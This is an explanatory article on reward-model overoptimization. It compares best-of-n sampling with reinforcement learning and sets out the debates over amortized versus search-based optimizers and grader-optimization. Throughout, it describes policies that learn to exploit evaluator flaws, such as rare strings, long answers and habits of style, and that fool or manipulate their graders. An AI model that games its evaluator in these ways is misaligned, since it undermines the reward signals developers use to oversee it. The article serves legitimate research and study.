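A developer can look for the decline by checking a sample of results against the truth at several values of n. Predicting it from a smaller trial is harder. In the software-bug test, Iyengar used at most six attempts per bug to forecast accuracy with up to 16. For selection by highest score, the detailed model of the verifier's errors was off by 3.3 percentage points on average, while extending the curve from the trial was off by 1.6. The model's forecast depended heavily on the highest scores, which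 are rare and so barely appear in a small trial. Replacing the observed distribution of extreme scores with a normal one changed the forecast from about 5 points too high to 7 points too low.

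## Does best-of-n overoptimize faster than reinforcement learning?

Both best-of-n and reinforcement learning can overoptimize a reward model. Gao and colleagues optimized the same reward models with both methods. As KL divergence increased, best-of-n improved faster and overoptimized sooner than reinforcement learning. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

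### The experiment

All the models were versions of GPT-3. Gao and colleagues started from policies trained to imitate human-written answers to a wide range of instructions, and most of their experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher score from the gold model always counted as better. The researchers used 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons to train the proxy reward models and the rest to test them. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because these did little better than guessing.

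They then optimized each proxy with best-of-n and, separately, with PPO. The PPO runs had no penalty for moving away from the original policy, except in one experiment on the penalty itself. To make scores comparable, they shifted every reward model's scores so that the original policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with only 12 million parameters chose these answers:

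| n | Chosen answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scored the tornado far above the sponge, but the gold model did not. The gold model also scored the pothole slightly above the sponge, so it makes mistakes too. Gold reward varies erratically on a single question like this one, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions.

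### Two formulas

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold reward:

- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b are fitted separately for each method and each reward model. In both formulas, b controls how quickly the gains turn into losses. The loss term grows as d² for best-of-n but only as d·log d for reinforcement learning.

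A simple case shows why the square root of the KL divergence, d, is a natural scale. Suppose proxy rewards under the original policy are standard normal. The ideal KL-penalized policy multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its reward, which shifts the bell curve up by some amount t without changing its width. The KL divergence between the two curves is t²/2, so t = √2·d, and the proxy reward rises in proportion to d. In the experiments, proxy reward also rose roughly in proportion to d at high KL, but a straight line didn't fit well enough to predict it accurately.

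Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had only seen results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. A fit to the early part of a run could predict the later part, but the formula was chosen after the later results had been seen. The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably wrong for very light optimization. A version with log(1 + d) avoids this problem but extrapolated much worse.

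### Where the curves peak

Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero.

For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). The gain is gone at d = a/b. This is twice the distance to the peak, or four times the KL divergence. (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold reward, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

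For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward is a − b·log d − b, so the reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b·d. The gain falls to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is e times the distance at the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. By these formulas, the gold reward declines more gradually under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n, relative to the distance at which each peaks.

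The four coefficients in this example are invented to show the shapes of the curves. For best-of-n, suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. The gold reward then peaks at 1 when d = 2 (4 nats), which takes about 147 samples, and falls back to zero at d = 4 (16 nats). The last column below uses a = 0.6 and b = 0.24 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
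|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | −0.53 | 1.08 |
| 100 | over 10⁴³ | out of reach | 0.47 |

With these numbers, best-of-n is ahead of reinforcement learning at 4 nats and far behind at 16. But reaching 16 nats takes about 24 million answers to a question, and nobody is likely to draw that many. A real system would run out of computing power long before best-of-n lost all its gains.

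### Nats or proxy reward?

Best-of-n both optimizes and overoptimizes faster than reinforcement learning per nat of KL divergence from the original policy. Gao and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as "far less KL-efficient", since PPO keeps moving away from the original policy while best-of-n stays close to it.

The two methods' curves are much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. At first, reinforcement learning needs a larger increase in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but its gold reward peaks higher. Best-of-n might therefore be better for light optimization, while reinforcement learning might be better if the developer can stop at the peak.

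This second comparison is less precise than the first. Gao and colleagues never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, so they judged the similarity from a plot. They also used mostly default PPO settings, and say that other settings might produce different trends.

They reject KL divergence as a common yardstick because the same divergence can come from trivial or important changes. Suppose a model opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training makes it always use "Sure". This adds 0.69 nats and changes nothing that matters. Ten independent habits like this would add 6.9 nats, as much as best-of-2,800, without changing the proxy or gold reward. But if a model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, making it always answer "yes" also adds 0.69 nats and could change its behaviour completely.

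The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers comparisons between best-of-n and PPO valid in some contexts because KL divergence can be measured for both. It can, but that doesn't make a nat of KL divergence under one method equivalent to a nat under the other.

The difference in KL efficiency also reflects PPO more than trained policies in general. Among all policies within a given KL divergence of the original, the ideal KL-constrained policy has the highest average proxy reward by definition. If the proxy reward has a standard normal distribution under the original policy, the ideal policy gains 2.83 at 4 nats. Best-of-147 gains about 2.64 at the same KL divergence, over 90% of the maximum. Khalaf and colleagues cite earlier proofs that best-of-n and KL-constrained reinforcement learning become equivalent in the limit. PPO's extra nats therefore suggest that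 actual training strayed from the ideal.

A model fine-tuned to imitate best-of-n's outputs perfectly would be an amortized policy with the same KL divergence, proxy reward and gold reward as best-of-n, so it would overoptimize at the same rate by any of these measures.

The two methods also compare differently by computing time, a measure Gao and colleagues didn't use. Doubling the number of samples increases the KL divergence of best-of-n by at most 0.69 nats. In their PPO runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadrupled it. Training can therefore reach KL divergences that best-of-n can't, although it gains less from each nat.

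### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold rewards with both methods. For best-of-n, both coefficients, a and b, changed smoothly and roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every size and vary only b.

Since b appears inside an exponential in the formula for reinforcement learning's peak, a small reduction in b can raise that peak a lot. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.24 to 0.20 raises the peak gold reward from 1.08 to 1.48 and moves the peak from 20 nats to 55. Lowering best-of-n's b by the same proportion raises its peak from 1.00 to 1.20 and moves it from 4 nats to 5.8. A developer who improves the evaluator may therefore gain more from the improvement when training against the evaluator than when searching with it, if the formulas still hold at those distances.

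Training on more comparisons gave better gold rewards and less overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693 on this task. Repeating the same data didn't help. Averaged over the different sizes, the loss was 0.686 after training once on 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after training four times on the same 2,000, and 0.655 after training once on 8,000 different comparisons.

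Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same test loss would be equally robust to optimization, even if one reached that loss by being larger and the other by training on more data. They found only weak evidence for this.

They also worked out what might happen if developers collected new comparisons and trained a new reward model several times during a run. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and every round follows the same formula with the same coefficients, the total gold reward is

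k · (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Retraining therefore adds b·d·log k to the gold reward. With the invented coefficients, four rounds would raise the gold reward at 20 nats from 1.08 to about 2.6. This calculation assumes that distances add up across rounds and that each new reward model is as good on the changed policy's answers as the first was on the original's. The formula must also fail if k is too large.

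Gao and colleagues found little sign that a larger policy is better at finding an evaluator's mistakes. They compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. They tried only two sizes, so they could easily have missed a trend.

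At a given KL divergence, the KL penalty let PPO reach a higher proxy reward but didn't measurably improve the gold reward. It only made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, so its effect on gold reward was like stopping early. Because the penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, the researchers set it to zero in all their other PPO runs. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

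### An accurate evaluator can be a poor teacher

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise, and an evaluator scores the good answer 0.001 higher. Best-of-2 returns the good answer 75% of the time, as it would if the difference were 1.

For reinforcement learning, the size of the difference in scores matters. If p is the probability of the good answer and Δ is the difference, the average reward is the bad answer's score plus p·Δ. If the policy's only parameter is the log odds of the good answer, the gradient of the average reward is p(1 − p)·Δ. At the start of training, this gradient is 1,000 times smaller with Δ = 0.001 than with Δ = 1. A KL penalty can make things worse. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the good answer more than 99.9%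 of the time if Δ = 1, but only about 50.2% of the time if Δ = 0.001, however long training lasts.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this contrast. If an evaluator is perfectly accurate, meaning that it ranks every pair of answers correctly, best-of-n always returns the best candidate in the sample, so no other evaluator can do better. But reinforcement learning with such an evaluator can be arbitrarily slow.

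The speed of reinforcement learning depends on the *reward variance*, which measures how much the scores differ among answers the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The result assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, and the minimum also depends on the network.

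They also construct an evaluator that ranks nearly every pair of answers wrongly but scores one good answer much higher than everything else. Training a simplified policy that has a separate parameter for each answer with this evaluator raises the true reward quickly, provided the good answer isn't too rare at the start. Best-of-n would do badly with the same evaluator. If the good answer comes up once in 1,000 samples, best-of-10 finds it about 1% of the time and otherwise returns the worst of its ten candidates.

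Their main experiment used Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a separate reward model as the ground truth. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by squeezing the ground-truth scores closer together without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but low variance. They normalized all the reward models to a common scale.

| Evaluator | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Reward variance |
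|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's own answers | 66% | 0.63 |
| Proxy trained only on other models' answers | 59% | 0.31 |
| Ground truth | 100% | 0.26 |
| Squeezed ground truth | 100% | 0.11 |

The squeezed evaluator raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy worked better than training on the ground truth. After one pass, an evaluator's variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28, but this figure depends heavily on including an evaluator that was perfectly accurate but hard to learn from. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

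Reinforcement learning can be slow with an accurate evaluator, but this is not overoptimization, because correct rankings contain no errors for the policy to exploit. Razin and colleagues observed that the true reward levelled off sooner with inaccurate proxies, and could fall if training went on long enough. Accurate evaluators also tended to produce policies that had moved fewer nats from the initial policy for the same true reward. So accuracy still helps against overoptimization, but a reward model chosen for accuracy alone may work well for best-of-n but badly for training.

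The same evaluator can also suit one policy and not another, because different policies write different answers. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four publicly available reward models, the best reward model depended on the language model. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in proxy reward for every policy, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise by as much.

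*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) similarly found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

### Evidence from newer models

Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with real training runs, and no study seems to have repeated that comparison on language models from 2025 or 2026. Coste and colleagues ran both methods in 2023, but they were testing whether ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites separate studies for reinforcement learning, best-of-n and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers. All three can overoptimize, but the studies used different models and evaluators, so they can't show which does so first. Aouad and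 colleagues only approximated KL-penalized training and left real training runs for future work.

More recently, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied training alone in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. The judges were language models that picked the better of two stories, some after writing out their reasoning and others immediately. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote two stories, the judge chose between them, and an online version of DPO made the winner more likely relative to the loser. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes served as the gold standard.

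The judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced policies with a higher peak gold rating. The average difference across the eight was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means the higher-rated policy would win about two thirds of the time. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause.

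Some runs clearly showed overoptimization. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a reasoning judge of the same size reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the judge had a rating of 542 at that step, so the judge's extra training no longer gave any advantage. An earlier checkpoint of the reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

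Policy size mattered more here than it did in Gao and colleagues' experiment. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Raychev and colleagues measured when policies peaked in training steps and Gao and colleagues measured it in nats.

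Their results on the KL penalty fit the idea that it works like early stopping. With a judge that answered immediately, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. The policy with the stronger penalty had moved only about 0.06 nats by its peak, compared with 0.89 for the other, so it had hardly begun to change. (These KL figures come from smoothed data and are approximate.)

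The gold ratings warrant some caution because the gold judge answers immediately, like the judges that did best, and comes from the same model family. When Raychev and colleagues had a different and much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the stories from policies trained by immediate-answer judges in only 42. In one of the settings where those policies had the higher gold rating, 94% of their stories began with the same line.

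## Why are amortized optimizers said to be less prone to Goodhart's law?

A search that consults an evaluator before every decision has many chances to find the evaluator's mistakes, whereas a trained policy mostly repeats what worked in training. The AI safety researchers Beren Millidge and Alex Turner published similar arguments in 2022, but Millidge's post doesn't mention Goodhart's law, and Turner is mainly concerned with what an agent is trying to achieve, which is a separate question from whether it searches.

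### Millidge's argument

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortized Optimization* (2022), Millidge applies the distinction between direct and amortized optimization to AI safety. His examples of direct optimizers are Monte Carlo tree search and AIXI, a theoretical agent that picks the best of all possible plans but could not run on a real computer. He counts almost all of today's machine learning as amortized, including language models and reinforcement learning without planning. Abram Demski had made a similar distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019), between processes that compare many options and processes that take only one path, like a thermostat.

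Millidge argues that more computing power affects the two kinds of system differently. A direct optimizer with unlimited computing power finds whatever maximizes its objective. A larger search may find a strategy that a smaller one missed, so the system's behaviour can become arbitrarily different from anything it did before. An amortized optimizer with unlimited computing power fits the solutions in its training data as well as possible. If those data make unsafe behaviour improbable, a better fit makes the system safer. The main remaining risk is *misgeneralization*, in which the policy gives a high probability to dangerous behaviour that the data don't support.

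Amortized systems also need far more data than systems that search at runtime. A chess program that uses tree search can become arbitrarily strong given only the rules and enough computing power, but an amortized one has to be trained on millions of games. Millidge therefore thinks sudden jumps in ability are much less likely in amortized systems.

He also expects such systems to improve according to *scaling laws*, regular curves on which each further gain takes several times as much data and computation. He infers from this that developers could, in theory, predict how a system will behave in unfamiliar situations before they deploy it. A commenter asked what justifies this step, since nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations. This is a serious gap in the argument, because a curve might show that errors on unfamiliar inputs are getting rarer without showing which ones remain.

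The same reasoning implies limits on what amortized systems can do. Millidge considers asking a future language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. No such book exists in the training data, so a better model would only imitate more accurately what people today would write if they tried to imagine one. Similarly, training on good human work doesn't particularly push a policy toward writing that fools an evaluator or writing that is better than its examples.

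Millidge concludes that amortized agents are probably much safer overall. He argues that a direct optimizer's safety depends entirely on its reward function, while developers of an amortized optimizer can also shape its dataset. But he expects advanced AI to combine the two, relying mostly on amortization, though he says he is very uncertain about this. In a later forum comment, he wrote that most of the danger lies in hybrids like AlphaGo, whose search and learned policy improve each other.

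### How Goodhart's law came into it

If everything depends on a direct optimizer's reward function, errors in that function matter a great deal. Readers extended this idea to claim that amortized policies exploit fewer of these errors, but Millidge doesn't make that claim.

In 2023 a forum user called DragonGod summarized the post in *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*. According to a table in the summary, direct optimizers can diverge arbitrarily from their previous behaviour in unfamiliar situations, while the learned function constrains amortized ones. A reader asked whether amortized systems would be less prone to the usual problems of maximizing agents. According to the reply, which was more cautious, an amortized policy may look like a direct optimizer on familiar inputs and "diverge arbitrarily far" on others. The table and the reply are compatible, because a policy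 can be limited to what it has learned and still do something nobody intended.

A commenter on Millidge's post brings up Goodhart's law. To illustrate Millidge's distinction, the commenter compares *rejection sampling*, also called best-of-n, with reinforcement learning against a reward model, and suggests leaving out the KL penalty to make the comparison exact.

The commenter cites the overoptimization experiments by Gao and colleagues and takes their two different formulas as evidence of a meaningful difference between the methods. This difference is clear when measured by KL divergence but much smaller when measured by proxy reward. The commenter also limits the conclusion to prompts like those used in training and proposes a similar experiment on unfamiliar ones. Its results would be hard to interpret, because a drop in quality could come from either overoptimization or misgeneralization.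 Researchers could tell these apart only with a gold model that was reliable on the unfamiliar prompts.

The comparison uses Millidge's categories loosely. His amortized optimizer learns from examples of successful solutions, and the commenter acknowledges that reinforcement learning doesn't quite fit. His direct optimizers build their own options, whereas best-of-n takes its options from a trained language model.

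### Turner's argument

Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She could make him care about working hard or about how highly she would rate his plans. At first, he would behave the same either way. But as the boy who cares about ratings gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and gives higher ratings to plans that keep him near the teacher. Eventually he finds that strange scribbles on a blackboard would make his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such plans.

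Turner calls the second version's way of thinking *grader-optimization*. For an agent that wants high evaluations, a plan that fools the evaluator is as useful as a good plan. Turner describes the result as the optimizer's curse at its strongest. When he chooses between three research projects, he may misjudge one of them, but probably not by much, whereas an agent that considers every possible plan will find the most overrated one.

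Turner also argues that some ways of fooling an evaluator are far more common than others. Suppose an agent can take any of 10 actions at each of 100 steps, which gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans. If 20 particular actions at the start fool the evaluator whatever comes next, then 10⁸⁰ plans start with that trick. If another trick takes 30 actions, only 10⁷⁰ plans start with it. An agent that chose at random among the plans with either trick would use the shorter one 10 billion times as often. He worries that building a second AI to manipulate the evaluator might take fewer actions than manipulating it directly.

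In December 2022, Turner clarified that an agent is a grader-optimizer only if the evaluator's output is the main or only thing it is trying to optimize. If he thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he isn't a grader-optimizer, but he would be if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun. He objects to a trained agent that pursues high evaluations for their own sake, but not to using an evaluator in training to adjust a policy, as reinforcement learning does.

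Turner's distinction is therefore different from Millidge's. In best-of-n, the language model that writes the candidates needn't be trying to get a high score, even though the selection step uses only the score. A policy trained by reinforcement learning might have learned to aim for high scores, which would make it a grader-optimizer even if it never compared two options. Turner separately criticizes using a fixed rule to choose the best of all possible plans, and that criticism applies directly to search.

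### Is the evaluator out of the picture?

Amortized policies are said to be less prone to Goodhart's law because they don't optimize against the evaluator when they make a decision. This is supposed to keep their outputs near their training data, so they run into fewer of the evaluator's errors than a search would.

The first step is true by definition for policies that Amos calls fully amortized, and it brings a real benefit. If an evaluator is unbiased, its error averages zero on any option chosen in advance. A trained policy in effect chooses its option in advance, because its training ended before the new prompt arrived, so it can't have learned errors peculiar to that prompt. In the earlier example where quality and error had equal variance, the best-scored of 100 options had an expected score of 3.55, half of which was error. A trained policy's output would have no such error on average.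 But it would also lack the other half, which was real quality, because the policy can't identify which of those 100 options is unusually good.

However, a policy can learn to exploit errors that recur from prompt to prompt. If a reward model overrates long answers everywhere, the policy can learn to write long answers and will keep doing so after training, when the reward model is no longer used. The optimization against the evaluator still happens, but during training, and there may be a lot of it. A training run that scores 500 responses at each of 2,000 steps queries the reward model a million times.

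A trained network might also carry out its own search. AI safety researchers call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. Millidge raises this possibility in a postscript, because for some problems learning to search may be the best way to reproduce the solutions in the data. He thought the networks of 2022 were poorly suited to this, since they process each input in a fixed number of steps and can't easily branch. But he noted that a language model can pass information forward through the text it writes, and he described step-by-step reasoning as a very basic form of planning. This exception matters more now that many models write out long reasoning before they answer.

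Several commenters thought Millidge was too confident even about a single pass through the network. One argued that nobody knows what architecture a search requires, and that a model that imitates people who plan may itself be doing something close to planning. Another replied that a huge amount of training could produce rules of thumb that look like planning, so behaviour alone can't show whether a model is planning. Others pointed out that developers can build a search around an amortized model.

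An internal search would use whatever standard the network had learned, not necessarily the original evaluator's score. That standard might share some of the evaluator's errors and add others. One forum writer therefore thought it plausible that openly building search into AI systems would speed up safe AI slightly more than unsafe AI, because a network that already had a search available would be less likely to develop a hidden one. But the writer wasn't confident enough to recommend working on it.

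### Do the outputs stay near the training data?

Millidge's argument is strongest for a policy that imitates a fixed set of human answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own training data, so it may stay close to that data and still end up far from the original model.

One commenter turned this into an objection to Millidge's argument about unlimited computing power. A developer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning would use most of any extra computation to gather more experience, rather than to fit the existing data more closely. With enough experience, the data would include the strategies a direct optimizer would have found, unless the agent's exploration ruled them out. The policy would then learn those strategies. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the bad strategies from the data, which might be as hard as removing them from a search.

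This objection seems right, so the second step holds only for policies trained on data from a safe source. A policy trained to copy a search has the same problem as the search. AlphaZero's policy head, for example, can learn the consistent mistakes of its tree search.

Best-of-n, on the other hand, does stay near the original model. It can return an output only if that output is among the n candidates, so

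P(best-of-n returns y) ≤ n · π₀(y)

where π₀(y) is the probability that the original model writes y in a single draw. If the original model writes a particular answer once in a billion draws, best-of-1,000 returns it at most once in a million attempts, however badly the evaluator overrates it. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty has no such limit, and enough training could make the same answer almost certain. Neither does a tree search that may consider every legal move. The second step therefore favours imitation over unrestricted search, but it favours best-of-n over reinforcement learning.

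A commenter also objected to Millidge's description of amortized systems as models of a probability distribution, arguing that "everything can be phrased as distribution modelling", so the description doesn't make a system any safer. Someone else answered that Millidge's account does rule some things out, such as the textbook from 2100.

A discussion under one of Turner's posts gives some mathematical support for the objection. In KL-penalized reinforcement learning with β = 1, the ideal policy gives each output y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(x, y)), where π₀ is the original distribution. If the reward is zero for every output that meets some condition, such as praising a certain company, and minus infinity for all others, the ideal policy is the original distribution restricted to outputs that meet the condition. So a system that samples from a conditional distribution, which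 sounds like pure modelling, is also the solution to an optimization problem.

Another participant thought this must be incomplete. Sampling a 600-token essay in praise of a company from GPT-3 would probably give something reasonable, while searching for the highest-scoring essay might give the word "good" 600 times. This difference is consistent with the mathematics, which describes the best distribution, whereas a search returns the single best output.

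The sampling becomes less safe as the condition becomes rarer. Restricting a model to the top-scoring thousandth of its outputs moves it log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from its original distribution, which is one nat further than best-of-1,000. In the earlier example, the evaluator gave its highest scores to the 1 output in 1,000 that was worthless, so this model would produce only worthless outputs.

### Does staying close avoid the evaluator's errors?

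The third step assumes that evaluators are reliable near the training data. They often are more reliable there, which is why robot planners and design searches do better when they don't search too far from it. But an evaluator can also be wrong about ordinary outputs. The reward model that gave higher scores to summaries ending in "What should I do?" was wrong about a common phrase, which a policy could learn to add to every otherwise normal summary.

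It also matters how much each system optimizes. A lightly trained policy may exploit fewer errors than best-of-10,000 sampling, but so would best-of-4. To show that amortization itself helps, one would have to compare amortized optimization with runtime search at the same proxy reward, the same gold reward or the same amount of compute. Millidge makes the argument without specifying any of these.

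### What if the policy learns the wrong values?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that Turner had compared a flawed evaluator with perfectly taught values. The mother might try to teach her son to value hard work but teach him to value difficult challenges instead. He would then enrol in harder and harder courses, and his grades would fall. Similarly, a developer who wants an AI to make diamonds might accidentally reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, and it could learn to value the pictures. Both the son and the AI would optimize strongly for slightly the wrong target, without fooling an evaluator at decision time.

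Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. An agent uses its values to choose plans and doesn't search for plans that fool those values, so a flaw in them may do little harm. He imagined having a bad value that controls his decisions only when someone shows him a certain QR code, and thought his life would probably be much the same. A grader-optimizer, in contrast, can fail by finding a single plan that its grader badly overrates.

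Shah answered that he was worried about values that point at the wrong thing, not about gaps, because an agent puts all its abilities into pursuing such a value. He also argued that an evaluator only needs to be good enough that the agent can't find its errors. Giving the evaluator the agent's reasoning and training history as well as the finished plan would make it harder to fool.

One of Shah's examples blurs Turner's distinction. Suppose an AI values diamonds and finds a way to make them with less energy but more impurities. It has to decide how impure a diamond can be, and its search for efficiency keeps leading it towards borderline cases. Turner answered that such an agent wants to avoid mistakes about what counts as a diamond, while a grader-optimizer looks for them. Shah replied that an agent that only wants high scores isn't making a mistake by its own standards when it gets one.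 It is mistaken only by its designers' standards, and by those standards an agent that learned the wrong values is mistaken too.

Steven Byrnes made much the same point. A programmer wants diamonds as the programmer understands them. One kind of AI pursues diamonds as the AI understands them, and the other pursues diamonds as the evaluator understands them. Either understanding can differ from the programmer's, so either AI can produce something that looks to the programmer like an exploit. Byrnes thought Turner's arguments really applied to simple evaluators that never get updated. After the two talked, Turner attributed most of the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing.

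Wei Dai questioned whether considering only a few plans is enough to keep an agent safe. People consider few plans at a time, yet still invent cults and destructive ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, and could come across harmful ideas just as often. Turner accepted that such ideas may be more common than he had thought, but said this didn't affect his main point, which was about agents that actively look for them.

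Wei Dai also suggested that an AI that gives up maximizing would lose out to one that doesn't. Turner thought the opposite, because an agent that searches every possible plan has to spend effort protecting its evaluator from its own search. An agent would do better to avoid whole regions of plans that are likely to be deceptive.

Even if Turner is right about which kind of agent to build, developers would still need a good evaluator to build it. Shah pointed out that if an AI puts a picture of diamonds in front of its camera during training and the developers reward it, they may end up with an AI that wants pictures. To train an agent that wants real diamonds, they have to notice the trick during training.

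## When does a trained policy exploit an evaluator more than search does?

A trained policy can exploit an evaluator more than best-of-n sampling when the original model rarely produces outputs that exploit a flaw, but the same flaw works on many prompts. A training run samples far more outputs than a search for one answer, and it makes high-scoring outputs more likely to recur. Some training methods also take a maximum over their own estimates, which selects for errors during training.

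### Flaws that best-of-n rarely finds

Suppose one output in a million contains an odd string of characters that the reward model scores above everything else, whatever the prompt. Best-of-1,000 returns such an output only when one is among the 1,000 candidates, which happens on about 0.1% of prompts. Returning one on half of all prompts would take about 693,000 candidates per prompt.

Suppose an evaluator overrates answers that contain a certain string, which the initial policy produces about once in a million outputs. A training run that samples ten million outputs will produce the string about ten times. If the algorithm reinforces it, the policy may end up putting it in every answer. The policy can then repeat the exploit with a single sample per answer and without running the evaluator. Gao and colleagues write that best-of-n, by contrast, "searches very locally around the initial policy".

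Whether sampling the string ten times is enough depends on how much each sample changes the policy. Suppose each one doubles the string's probability and nothing else affects it. The string first appears after a million outputs on average, then after another 500,000, then another 250,000, and after about two million the policy produces it almost every time. If each sample raises the probability by only 10%, this takes about 11 million outputs, so a run of ten million may or may not be long enough. At 1% per sample it takes about 100 million, and the string would be almost as rare at the end of the run as at the start.

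With a KL penalty, how often the policy produces the string depends on the size of the evaluator's mistake. A policy that always produced the string would have a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the original model. If β = 0.1, all other outputs score the same, and the reward model overrates the string by 1.38 points, the ideal policy uses it in half its answers. If the mistake is half that size, the ideal policy uses the string in only about one answer in 1,000.

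The flaw also has to recur across prompts. If every prompt had its own one-in-a-million flaw, and the ten million outputs were spread over 10,000 prompts, training would draw only 1,000 outputs for each prompt. It would be no more likely than best-of-1,000 to find any particular flaw, and any flaw it found would not help it on new prompts.

Training can also build up combinations that almost never occur by chance. Suppose a reward model gives extra credit for each of ten habits of style, and each habit appears independently in one output in ten. All ten appear together in only one output in ten billion, and best-of-1,000 sampling usually returns an output with five of them. But an output with just two or three habits scores above average, so training can make each habit more common until the policy has all ten.

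### A maximum inside the training process

*Q-learning* is a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward that will follow it, with later rewards counting for less. When action a in state s brings a reward r and leads to state s′, the method moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over the actions a′ available in s′

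where γ is the discount factor. The finished policy simply takes the action with the highest estimate. Q is therefore a learned evaluator, and every training update contains a small search over it.

In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) pointed out that this maximum is too high on average even when the errors in the individual estimates average zero. If five actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with a variance of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.16. Thrun and Schwartz assumed errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. For n equally good actions, the highest estimate is then too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With five actions and a variance of 1, this comes to 1.15, so the shape of the error distribution hardly matters here.

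This is the optimizer's curse again, but Q-learning also copies the overestimate into the training target for the previous action. Suppose every state in a long chain offers five actions with a true value of 0, each estimated with an independent error, and γ is 0.99. The highest estimate averages 1.16 in the last state, 2.31 in the state before it, and about 11 in the tenth state from the end.

If all values were too high by the same amount, the policy would still choose the right actions, but the amount usually varies. Suppose one route leads to a state with two actions worth 0.5 each, and another leads to a state with ten actions worth 0 each. With the same errors as before, the highest estimate averages 1.06 in the first state and 1.54 in the second, so Q-learning will tend to choose the worse route because it leads to a state with more actions that can be overestimated.

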